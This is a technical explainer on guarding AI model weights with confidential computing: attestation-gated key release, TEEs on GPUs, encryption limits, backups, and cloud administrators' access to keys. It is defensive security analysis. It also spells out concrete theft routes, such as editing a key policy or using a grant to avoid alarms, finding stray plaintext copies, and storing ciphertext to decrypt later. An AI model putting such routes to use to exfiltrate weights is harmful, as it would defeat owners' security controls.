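# Which routes to stealing AI model weights confidential computing closes, and which it leaves open

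## How confidential computing guards weights, and when a theft route counts as closed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them. A model consists of its weights and its architecture, the fixed plan of which number multiplies what. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture can run the model on their own machines, outside the owner's filters and monitoring. The thief also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, since many engineers must know it anyway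 and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

Encryption routinely protects a weight file on a disk and on a network. But running a model means multiplying inputs by the actual values of the weights, so the machine needs them in plaintext, or unencrypted form. Techniques that compute on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged them too immature for models of this size, and *OTRO* (2026) still found them too slow for interactive use. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere, and confidential computing lets the owner choose where and demand proof that the weights are going there before handing over the decryption key. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) as the protection of data in use by computing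 inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment.

Companies already sell AI services that use confidential computing, though mostly to protect customers' prompts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among the smaller providers that do so, and reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. The same technology can guard weights against the company that hosts them, but only if the owner ties the weights' decryption key to it. A provider's proof that prompts stay private does not show who can obtain that key.

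### The protected part of the machine

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or alter. In a data centre, the rest of the machine is the host, which is the physical server and the provider's software on it. The most powerful piece of that software is the hypervisor, which creates and manages virtual machines and can ordinarily read whatever is inside them. The processor prevents this by encrypting the TEE's memory with keys that, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system ever has. The hardware also switches off debugging aids such as breakpoints and traces inside the TEE.

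Older designs such as Intel's SGX enclose a single process. A confidential virtual machine encloses a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and applications; AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. This suits large models because a confidential virtual machine can use several terabytes of memory, whereas moving data in and out of a process-sized enclave adds overhead. But everything inside the boundary joins the trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software that must all work correctly for the protection to hold, and a full operating system adds a lot of code to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a leaner TEE would avoid that extra attack surface.

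Large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the virtual machine's protection to them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes how a system called Omega sets this up. Before any data moves, the virtual machine checks the GPU's identity, firmware version and confidential-computing capabilities. The two then authenticate each other and agree on session keys. After that, the GPU rejects requests that arrive outside their encrypted channel, including requests from the host.

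### Where the weights are readable

Suppose a company has trained a model with 500 billion parameters and stores each one as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, which makes a 1 TB file. The company keeps the file encrypted in a cloud storage bucket and serves the model from one confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, each holding 125 GB of the weights.

The model is hypothetical, but NVIDIA lists its HGX B200 and HGX B300 systems as supporting confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's test of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on the B300, confidential computing reduced throughput per GPU by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. NVIDIA was testing its own product with only one model, so an owner should repeat the measurement on the intended workload.

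A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND advises defenders to assume that 4 bits of each weight are enough for good performance, which reduces the amount to steal to 250 GB. Part of the file may also be enough if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. RAND therefore suggests setting the effective size at no more than a tenth of the size in memory, or 100 GB for this model.

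The table follows the file from the end of training to the moment of use.

| Stage | Where the weights are | State |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Training servers, checkpoints, researchers' copies | Plaintext, unless training itself ran inside a TEE |
| Encryption for deployment | The machine that encrypts the file | Plaintext going in, ciphertext coming out |
| Storage | Cloud bucket | Ciphertext |
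| Transfer to the server | Network, then the host's disks and memory | Ciphertext |
| Decryption | CPU memory of the confidential virtual machine | Plaintext to software inside it, ciphertext in the memory chips |
| Handover | Link from CPU to GPU | Ciphertext again, under a session key |
| Inference | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the GPU package | Plaintext behind access control |

Confidential inference does not protect the weights before they are encrypted for deployment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat training and backups as outside their design and warn that an insecure backup may defeat it. For the period before deployment, they suggest that the owner either harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext file as soon as the encrypted one exists, or train and encrypt inside a TEE from the start, so that nobody, including the owner, ever handles a readable copy. The second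 option gives much stronger protection but is much harder to build.

In the example, the weights are in plaintext in CPU memory because the virtual machine decrypts the file before encrypting it again for the GPUs. An accelerator could instead obtain the key itself, and the CPU would only pass along data it could not read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe that variant and a weaker one, which attaches a GPU with no confidential mode to the CPU's TEE. They call the weaker variant "not airtight", since the weights cross to the GPU unencrypted.

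Descriptions of GPU memory protection differ. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* counts weights in GPU memory as protected, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* refers to "memory-encrypted" workloads. *CloakLM* (2026) explains more exactly that the GPU controls who may read its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but stores the data there in plaintext. According to the paper, every pass through the model reads the weights, so encrypting each access would be too slow. Access control can work as well as encryption against hostile software, but it doesn't protect against someone who reads the memory cells directly.

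### How the key reaches the right machine

The server can't use the encrypted file until it receives the decryption key, and it should receive the key only if it is running code the owner approved. Measurements and attestations make it possible to check this. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into a TEE, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of them changes. An attestation is a statement that lists the TEE's measurements and firmware versions, signed by the chip with a private attestation key. NVIDIA says this key is fused into its GPUs at the factory and is never exposed to any software, firmware or host system.

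*RFC 9334*, the internet's reference architecture for remote attestation, defines three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Here the attester is the confidential virtual machine. The relying party is the key service, which holds the key to the encrypted weights and decides who may use it. The key service often acts as the verifier too.

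Before deployment, the owner encrypts the weights *W* with a data key *K* to produce the ciphertext *C*. The key service receives *K*, or more often a second key that unlocks a wrapped copy of *K*, together with a policy that lists the acceptable measurements and firmware. The release sequence below is the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a single-use challenge added from the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that OPAQUE released in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the standard.

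1. The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures the image as it loads. The virtual machine fetches *C* from the bucket by way of the host, which sees only ciphertext.
2. Software inside the TEE generates a temporary key pair. The private half stays in protected memory. The virtual machine also collects attestations from the GPUs.
3. The key service sends a random challenge that it will accept only once. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements, the challenge and the temporary public key.
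4. The key service checks that the signature leads back through valid certificates to the chip's manufacturer, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the measurements and firmware versions satisfy the policy.
5. If every check passes, the key service encrypts *K* to the temporary public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but cannot open it. The virtual machine recovers *K*, decrypts *C* and loads the weights into the GPUs.

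In symbols, the server sends Sign<sub>*a*</sub>(*m*, *n*, *p*) and receives Enc<sub>*p*</sub>(*K*), where *m* is the measurements, *n* is the challenge, *p* is the temporary public key and *a* is the attestation key.

Each signed item blocks a particular attack. Without *m*, any program in a genuine TEE could obtain *K*, including one written to print it. Without *p*, the host could substitute its own public key and decrypt *K*. The challenge *n* prevents an attacker from replaying an old report to get *K* encrypted to an old public key. That encrypted copy is worthless without the matching private key, but the attacker could have the private key if the old report came from a machine whose firmware had a flaw that the manufacturer has since repaired.

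Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't establish whether that code is safe. A server program with a function that exports its weights will still produce a valid attestation, and the key service will release the key if that program is on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source. They also want the program to be a generic loader with no secrets of its own, because anyone can take the image apart. The launch measurement also doesn't cover the weights, which are loaded afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how to add them by having the measured server hash the weights it has loaded and bind the hash into the signed evidence. A verifier who trusts the server's code can then trust the hash too.

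The exchange usually happens once, at start-up. If an attacker breaks into the inference server later, the launch report is still true and the server already has *K*. Removing a machine from the policy stops the next release, but does not by itself take *K* back from a virtual machine that is still running. The whole procedure also depends on the attestation key staying in its chip, because a thief who extracted that key could produce signatures identical to the chip's.

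Passing OPAQUE's public test suite confirms the logic of the code, but an owner still has to test the machine that will hold the weights. The suite runs its 91 checks on synthetic evidence and skips cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds.

The informative tests are those that should fail. In the example deployment, the owner can request the key separately with one byte of the server image changed, debug mode on, GPU confidential mode off, an old attestation report, and a public key that differs from the signed one. If any request succeeds, the key does not depend on the attestation as the design assumes. Debug mode is worth testing first because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, a machine outside any TEE probably can too.

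### The attacker the design assumes

*Confidential Inference Systems* assumes that the attacker has complete control of every machine in the system outside the TEE, including the server the TEE runs on, and of all networks and storage, including the bucket with the encrypted weights. The attacker could be an intruder or a dishonest insider. The model owner, the cloud provider and the customer also treat one another as potential thieves. In the example, the host that fetches the file and relays the key exchange is therefore assumed to be hostile.

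This attacker can still switch the server off. NVIDIA's architecture for confidential AI services, which also treats the host and the cloud provider as untrusted, does not cover attacks on availability or vulnerabilities in the application inside the TEE. Leaving out availability doesn't matter for weight theft, but leaving out application vulnerabilities is serious because the application reads the weights in plaintext.

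Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort the remaining risks by where they come from. Systemic risks come from components the deployment has to trust. They include a flaw in the processor's isolation, a tampered part from a supplier, a broken cipher, and a stolen attestation key. Introduced risks come from the deployment itself, such as an overly permissive key policy or a parsing bug in the server program. An owner can find introduced risks through audits and testing. Most owners can do little about systemic risks beyond following disclosures and patching quickly, although for the most sensitive models RAND recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws.

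RAND's report also sets three conditions that confidential computing must meet to count towards Security Level 4, the second highest of its five levels, which aims to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. The TEE must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored only there. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. In 2024 RAND judged that confidential computing on GPUs failed the first condition and might not be ready for production. Eight-GPU systems have since arrived, which weakens the doubt about readiness but does not address physical attack. The example deployment fails the second condition by design, because its key is stored in a service outside the TEE, and whoever controls that service can release the key. Most deployments will also keep the key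 outside the TEE, because a key service there is far easier to build and run.

### Thirty-eight ways in, and three verdicts

A design can look complete against the attackers its designers considered and still miss others. RAND's report offers a fair test because RAND compiled its list of attacks without confidential computing in mind. The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories, drawn from the literature and interviews with some thirty experts. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real-world attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public. The table gives the nine categories and, for each, what a thief might start with in the example deployment.

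| RAND's category | Vectors | What the thief might start with |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Code on the host, or inside the confidential virtual machine |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An administrator's login |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | A flaw in the key service's checks, or a secret signing key |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | A forgotten plaintext copy |
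| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | The model's public interface, or a bug in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A tap on a link, or signals that leak from the hardware |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | The server itself |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A component altered before it arrived |
| Human intelligence | 5 | An employee who cooperates, willingly or under threat |

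The categories are separate paths to the same file, so RAND concludes that further investment against one does not make up for a gap in another. The number of defended vectors is therefore a poor measure of safety. In RAND's example, a system has comprehensive security except for one extra, less secure copy of the weights, and the thief takes that copy.

RAND regards the large size of frontier models as an advantage to the defender because a terabyte is slow to move. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so an attack that leaks data far too slowly to steal the weights may still steal the key. To recover the weights, the attacker then needs only a copy of the encrypted file, which the design allows to sit in ordinary cloud storage.

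The analysis of each route covers what access the thief has, what that access yields with and without the TEE, what must be true for the difference to hold, and what the thief would attack next. Encrypting a stored file does not require a TEE, so the analysis separates the effect of storage encryption from what the TEE adds.

The answers give each route one of three verdicts. A route is closed if access that used to give a thief plaintext weights no longer does, as long as named assumptions hold. It has moved if the thief must now attack a different, identifiable target, such as the key service. It is left open if the same access still yields the weights.

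It can be hard to tell whether a theft route is closed or has only moved, because a determined thief always has something else to try. The route has moved if a person or system outside the TEE could, in the course of its normal work, supply what the thief needs to use the stolen material, and it is closed if only the failure of a named assumption would make that material usable.

A dishonest operator of the host in the example could record the whole key exchange and keep a copy of the encrypted file. On an ordinary virtual machine, *K* would arrive in memory that the operator can read, and the operator could then decrypt the full terabyte. With the TEE, the operator has only *C*, a signed report, and a copy of *K* that only the temporary private key can open. This holds if the key service took the public key from the signed report, the approved program never writes out *K* or the private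 key, no attestation key has leaked, and the encryption is sound. But the key service can still release *K*, which opens the copied file on any computer, so the theft route has moved to the key service. The operator could instead copy the virtual machine's encrypted memory, but no outside service holds the key to that. Only a failure in the processor's own protection would make the copy readable, so this route is closed for as long as that protection holds.

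## Stolen disks, storage buckets and backups

A thief can steal the weights from storage without going near the running server. In the example deployment, the 1 TB file sits in a cloud bucket, on the provider's drives behind that bucket, and in the owner's backups. Sensitive data often leaks from such places. RAND lists a stolen government laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members, backups of Uber's user data that attackers found in a less secure environment, and hard drives that companies disposed of without properly destroying the data. None of these cases involved model weights, but owners keep weights on the same kinds of equipment.

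### What a stolen login can decrypt

With ordinary encryption at rest, the storage system encrypts data as it writes and decrypts data as it reads. Someone who steals a drive gets only ciphertext, provided the decryption key is not on the same drive. This encryption doesn't stop a thief who logs in or uses a valid access token or key, because the storage system decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data because an access token granted more permissions than intended, and RAND also cites dozens of Amazon cloud administrator keys that turned up in public software packages.

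The owner can instead encrypt the weights before uploading them, usually by envelope encryption. A data key *K* encrypts the weights *W*, and a second key *L*, which stays in the key service, encrypts *K*. The bucket then holds Enc<sub>*K*</sub>(*W*) and the wrapped key Enc<sub>*L*</sub>(*K*). To read the weights, a machine sends the wrapped key to the key service and gets *K* back. The service handles 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, and each copy of the weights can have its own data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that decryption then depends on authorization from the key service rather than on knowing a key.

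The protection therefore depends largely on what the key service requires before it releases *K*. If a password or server credential is enough, anyone who steals it can obtain *K* and decrypt the file anywhere. An attestation-gated key can't be obtained with a stolen password or credential alone.

| What the thief has | Storage system encrypts | Owner encrypts, login releases *K* | Owner encrypts, attestation releases *K* |
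|---|---|---|---|
| A drive from the storage system | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| A login that can read the bucket | Plaintext weights | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| A login that can read the bucket and use the key | Plaintext weights | Plaintext weights | Ciphertext |
| An unencrypted backup from before deployment | Plaintext weights | Plaintext weights | Plaintext weights |

The TEE changes the result only in the third row, and even there the stolen login is still of some use to the thief. Attestation identifies the code and the type of chip, but not the machine's owner. Unless the policy also restricts which machines may receive *K*, the thief could run the approved program on their own genuine confidential server. That program would answer prompts without giving up the weights, but the decrypted model would be on hardware the thief can take apart. The policy should therefore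 require the login as well as the attestation, and name the permitted machines where the platform allows it.

A thief who copies the bucket now also needs *K* from the key service, so the weights are protected only if the service releases *K* only to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that any rule that accepts a request from outside the TEE lets the requester decrypt the weights, and a person who can edit the policy can add such a rule. Owners have a reason to make an exception for backups, because losing *L* means losing every backup that depends on it. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations may give some operations or legal staff "break glass" access to all the relevant keys. RAND's highest security level forbids alternative access and key recovery, so losing the key can mean losing the model. An owner who cannot accept that risk should guard the recovery key as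 carefully as the weights.

### Encrypting a terabyte within the cipher's limits

All of this assumes that the encryption is sound, and large files can exceed its limits. AES-GCM, a common method, uses the key, a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key) and a running counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then combines them with the plaintext. The counter has 32 bits and advances once every 16 bytes, so it eventually runs out. *Special Publication 800-38D* (2007), the method's specification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore limits a message to 2<sup>39</sup> − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. The 1 TB file must be split into at least 15 messages.

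If two different files share a key and a nonce, they also share a stream, which cancels out when someone combines the two ciphertexts:

Enc<sub>*K*</sub>(*W*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ Enc<sub>*K*</sub>(*W*<sub>2</sub>) = *W*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *W*<sub>2</sub>

Here ⊕ means comparing the files bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Anyone who already has *W*<sub>1</sub> can then compute *W*<sub>2</sub> without a key. This could happen if *W*<sub>1</sub> is a published model and *W*<sub>2</sub> is the owner's private fine-tune of it. NIST says a repeated nonce probably also lets an attacker forge ciphertext that passes the authenticity check.

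When software picks nonces at random, NIST allows at most 2<sup>32</sup> encryptions per key, about 4.3 billion, to keep repeated nonces unlikely. At that limit, the chance of any repeat among random 96-bit nonces is about one in 8.6 billion. An owner reaches the limit sooner if the software cuts the file into smaller pieces.

| Piece size | Encryptions per 1 TB copy | Copies one key can encrypt |
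|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | about 244 million | 17 |
| 64 KiB | about 15.3 million | 281 |
| 1 MiB | about 954,000 | about 4,500 |
| Maximum (just under 64 GiB) | 15 | about 286 million |

Pieces of 1 MiB are a reasonable compromise. Their nonces and tags add only about 27 MB to the terabyte. Larger pieces would take longer to become usable, because the software should not use a piece until it has verified the authentication tag. NIST also says that GCM is poorly suited to very long messages, because longer ones give a forger better odds.

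Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed a cipher's limits because they are so large. The figures support the warning for software that encrypts the whole file as one message or splits it into very small pieces. With 1 MiB pieces, a single deployment copy uses about 0.02 per cent of the cipher's limit for one key. But an owner who also saved a 1 TB checkpoint every hour for six months under the same key would use nearly all of it.

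Using a new data key for every copy removes the problem, and envelope encryption makes new data keys easy to create. The software can then use the piece number as the nonce. NIST exempts 96-bit nonces built this way from the 2<sup>32</sup> limit, as long as the numbering never restarts under the same key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops considered the limit a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant of the method and asks whether 2<sup>64</sup> encryptions per key would be enough, but no draft standard came with it, so owners should design for the 2007 limits.

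### Copies outside the encryption

Encryption protects only the files it is applied to. A training run saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure, and a late checkpoint is almost the finished model. Researchers copy weights to other servers for experiments, and engineers convert them to new formats or quantize them (store each weight in fewer bits). The 4-bit version of the example model fits on a portable drive. A scheduled backup may have copied any of these files before the owner started encrypting.

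Some plaintext copies of the weights, as RAND notes, are deliberate copies that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't secured properly, and others are forgotten leftovers. Confidential inference doesn't prevent the theft of these copies, because a thief who finds one needs neither the decryption key nor access to the server.

The inference server can also create new plaintext copies of the weights. When a program crashes, the operating system may write the program's memory to disk as a crash dump, and when memory runs short, it may move some of the contents to a swap file. If the host does this to a confidential virtual machine, it saves only ciphertext. But the operating system inside the virtual machine works with plaintext, and its dumps and swap files go to a virtual disk that the host stores. A server program that converts the weights when it first loads them may save the result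 there too. The approved image should therefore turn off dumps and swap, or encrypt its disk with a key that it generates inside the TEE and never stores. These settings should be in the measured part of the image so that the attestation covers them.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives thieves fewer places to steal them from. At its second security level, RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies, but expects the organisation to either prevent copies that break its security rules or regularly search for them. At the third level, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, only 20 people can copy them, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

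Researchers still have to work with the model, so RAND suggests letting them run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out, with a quota of perhaps 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than eight years to take the example model's effective size of 100 GB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. RAND also suggests capping total output at 1 per cent of the weights' size per year (10 GB here), which would stop the intruder. These limits make research harder, since RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools require full access to the weights.

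### Destroying the plaintext, or never creating it

Destroying plaintext copies after encryption is the easier of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's two remedies, but it works only if every copy is destroyed. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the drive until something overwrites them, and doesn't remove backups or snapshots. Encrypting the training storage from the first checkpoint and later destroying its key is easier than deleting individual files, because it makes all the data encrypted under that key unreadable at once. Copies that researchers moved elsewhere still have to be found one by one.

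Once the owner has destroyed the plaintext weights, anyone who wants to fine-tune or quantize the model must first decrypt the encrypted file. Doing that on an ordinary server creates a new plaintext copy that could be stolen. The owner therefore has to run these jobs in a TEE, as with inference, or destroy the new plaintext after each job.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest the other remedy, training inside a TEE, for models that need RAND's two highest security levels, but they leave the design to others. Scale is a serious obstacle. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, so finishing a run of that size within a year would require thousands of GPUs working at once. NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems are far smaller, and the protection would have to cover the links between all the GPUs in the run.

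If an owner put only the last stages of training inside a TEE, the earlier checkpoints would remain outside in plaintext, and they contain most of the value of the training run. Even running all of the training inside a TEE would not close the route. The run still has to save checkpoints, so some service must hold the key to them, and a thief could target that service instead.

### Ciphertext kept for later

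A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until it can be decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this could happen through a later compromise of the key service, advances in code-breaking, greater computing power or quantum computers. They also say that encrypted weights can be kept in storage that is less secure than the TEE. That is reasonable for a bucket in daily use, but it doesn't justify making the bucket public, because the owner can never recall a copy.

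Changing keys does not protect a copy of the weights that has already been stolen. If a thief copies the bucket in January and the owner replaces *L* in March, the key service wraps the same *K* under the new key. Anyone who gets *K* out of the service in April can then open the January copy. If the owner also replaces *K* and encrypts the weights again, the January copy still opens with the old *K*. The owner can protect that copy only by destroying the old *K* and the old *L* everywhere, including in the key service's backups and on running servers, before the thief obtains either. The thief would then have to break the cipher to open the stolen file, so the route is closed. Many key services keep old keys by default so that old files stay readable, so an owner who relies on key changes should check this setting.

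A recorded key exchange may be easier to break than the encrypted file. If the temporary key pair that protects *K* in transit uses RSA or elliptic curves, a large enough quantum computer could derive the private key and recover *K*. The known quantum attacks on AES-256 would remain impractical. Quantum-resistant key exchange therefore does more for the long-term secrecy of the weights than a stronger file cipher would. That secrecy matters more if the model can help build weapons, because that ability remains after newer models have reduced the model's commercial value.

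### Finding the copies and trying to restore one

The check starts with an inventory of every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, converted versions and backups. For each copy, the owner records where it is, whether it is in plaintext, which key decrypts it, who can read it and when it will be destroyed. Searching all storage for very large files and for groups of similar files will find copies that nobody reported. The owner can also pick a few 32-byte sequences from the weight file and search for them on drives that should hold no plaintext. This search misses quantized and compressed copies, because their bytes differ. The owner should also deliberately crash a test server and then repeat the search, including on the server's virtual disk.

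The owner then restores a backup to an ordinary machine and tries to decrypt it, first with the backup operator's login and then with the inference server's credential. Both attempts should fail because the machine has no valid attestation. The test should include the oldest backup, which is the most likely to predate the encryption. A restore inside an approved TEE should succeed. Otherwise the owner has no usable backup, and staff will be tempted to keep a plaintext copy.

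## Cloud administrators and control of the decryption key

A thief who has copied the encrypted file still needs *K*, and three kinds of administrator can reach *K* through their ordinary work. The provider's host operators maintain the physical servers and the hypervisor. Its key-service operators maintain the system in which customers store their keys. The model owner's own cloud administrators run its cloud account, including the buckets, the virtual machines and the rules on who may use each key.

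| Administrator | Access without a TEE | What the TEE denies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's host operator | The virtual machine's memory, with *K* and the plaintext weights in it | That memory | Ciphertext, and the power to start or stop the server |
| Provider's key-service operator | *K*, if the provider's internal controls allow it | Nothing, because the key service is outside the TEE | The same access as before |
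| Owner's cloud administrator | The server, through a login, and *K*, through the key policy | The server, if the approved image accepts no logins | The key policy |

The condition in the last row is easy to miss. A confidential virtual machine shuts out the host, but its own operating system still admits anyone with a valid login. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treats protection from the cloud's operator and separation within the customer's own organisation as two dimensions of confidential computing, and having the first does not guarantee the second. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends an image with no interactive access, only trusted software, an internal firewall and read-only storage. If these settings are in the measured part of the image, an administrator who reverses them changes the measurement, and the key service should refuse to release *K*. These settings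 also stop the owner's engineers from logging in to investigate a fault, so they have to reproduce it on a test machine with dummy weights.

### How a policy edit steals the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a theft that does not involve the TEE. The owner keeps both the encrypted weights and the key with AWS, and an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker can use the account to find the bucket, see which key protects the file and edit the key policy to give the account decryption rights. The attacker can then get *K* from the key service and decrypt the weights on any computer.

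Throughout the theft, the inference server works normally and its attestation stays valid. The key service checks for an attestation only if its policy requires one, and the attacker has changed the policy. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the processor, the cipher or the server program.

The key may be even less protected than this example assumes. If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS applies a default one that gives the customer's account full access, including decryption, and lets the account grant that access through its general permission rules. An attacker who controls those rules can grant themselves decryption without editing the key policy. AWS suggests excluding decryption from the account's general access, which blocks this route, but an administrator who can still edit the key policy can restore the permission.

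An AWS customer can also give decryption rights through a grant, which AWS describes as a way to add permissions without changing the key policy or the account's other policies. An alarm triggered only by policy edits would therefore not go off if a thief used a grant.

This theft is hard to interrupt because it is quick. Copying the 1 TB file takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but the attacker can do it weeks in advance, and it may look like a routine backup. The altered policy then has to last only long enough for one request, which returns the 32-byte key *K*. By the time anyone reads an alarm about the edit, the attacker may have *K* and have restored the old policy.

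Confidential computing leaves this route open if one administrator account can, by itself, change the policy that controls the decryption key. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a separate cloud account with very few administrators. Someone who takes over the account with the storage bucket then gets only ciphertext. The account with the key becomes the better target, because the design already assumes that an attacker can copy the encrypted file. If that account also requires two people to approve every change, the remaining risk comes from those two people and anyone who can switch off the approval rule.

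### What the provider's own staff can reach

The owner's precautions don't restrict the provider's employees, whose access depends on how the provider has built its systems. AWS says that its Nitro System, the platform its current servers run on, gives no person or system any way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which returns customer data. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, its staff cannot debug some rare faults in place and must reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware.

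Outsiders have trouble checking such a claim, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, so an outside review carries some weight. AWS engaged NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022 to review the Nitro System's architecture, with a focus on specific claims about its programming interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). AWS (2026) says the review affirmed all of the system's security claims. But an architecture review assesses a design and cannot show that every host in use today matches it, and this review is nearly four years old.

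AWS has written the limits on operator access into its service terms, which may give a customer a legal claim after a breach but can't bring back stolen weights. It has also published mathematical proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine, the software that separates one customer's workload from another's. The proofs rule out errors such as buffer overflows if AWS's stated assumptions hold, including that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

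Protection from the provider itself also depends on who signs the attestation. On Nitro, the TEE requests its attestation from AWS's own hypervisor, so the owner relies on AWS to vouch for its own system. With AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key, and a dishonest cloud provider would have to defeat another company's hardware. Those chips close the host operator's direct route to the weights as long as their memory protection holds against a hostile hypervisor.

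Even perfect protection of the server's memory does not restrict the people who operate the key service. AWS says its staff run its key service through automation and secure interfaces that protect customer content, even against coerced disclosure. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a provider essentially has access to its own key service, both through the network and physically in the data centre, and could bypass the customer's policy.

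Both accounts can be true. AWS describes limits it has placed on its employees, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a provider that is hostile or has been taken over by an attacker, and so could remove those limits. NCC Group's reviews don't resolve this, because they covered the Nitro System and Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS. AWS's controls may well stop a single dishonest employee, but keeping the key in the provider's own service leaves this route open to the provider as a whole, whatever TEE the model runs in.

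### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. In each, a different group of people can override the release policy.

| Place | Who can override the policy | What the owner must build | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's key service | The owner's cloud administrators and the provider | Very little, since some providers support attestation conditions | A policy edit, or a compromised provider |
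| A machine the owner runs | That machine's administrators | A secure key store, an attestation verifier and a protected connection | An intruder on the machine, or a bug in the verifier |
| Inside a TEE | Whoever can approve new code for it | A key store and verifier that run in the TEE, and a way to survive restarts | A lost key, or a flaw in the TEE or its code |

The provider's service is the most convenient option and suits an owner who trusts the provider and worries mainly about stolen logins. That owner should still keep the key in a separate account, as described above.

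Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that running the key service on the owner's own machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That is true if the attacker controls only the cloud account, but someone who takes over the key machine can edit the policy there or read the key from its memory. A separate machine helps because it can have its own logins, have fewer administrators and run nothing else. It must also be out of the provider's reach, because host operators could read the key from the memory of an ordinary virtual machine rented from the same provider.

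Running a key machine also brings engineering risks. The requests now cross an outside network, and the verifier must correctly interpret evidence from several manufacturers. If it validates signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved image with a malicious one and still pass verification. The owner must also keep the machine available, since no inference server can start without it. NVIDIA's reference architecture, built on the open-source Confidential Containers project, includes a service that releases keys after attestation, so an owner doesn't have to write one from scratch.

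A key service inside the TEE can generate the key there and never release it, as RAND requires for its two highest security levels. But some virtual-machine TEEs have no persistent storage and no reproducible source of secret random numbers, so a key service that restarts cannot recover the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. A power failure would then destroy the key, and the model with it if no other copy existed. Several TEEs at different sites could hold the key and check one another's attestations before sharing it, but this adds still more code that has to be correct.

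Moving the key into a TEE doesn't remove human control. The key service will eventually need an update, and the old version must pass the key to the new one. Whoever can approve the new version could approve one that prints the key. The owner should therefore require several people to sign each update, and the old version should verify all the signatures before it passes on the key.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. The server in the example deployment needs *K* only when it starts, so the owner could connect the key service for a few minutes at each planned start. The rest of the time, an attacker with a stolen login couldn't reach the service. But if the server crashed at night, the model would stay down until someone connected the service. A business that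 adds and removes servers all day as demand changes would have to keep the key service online almost all the time.

### What the key service must check

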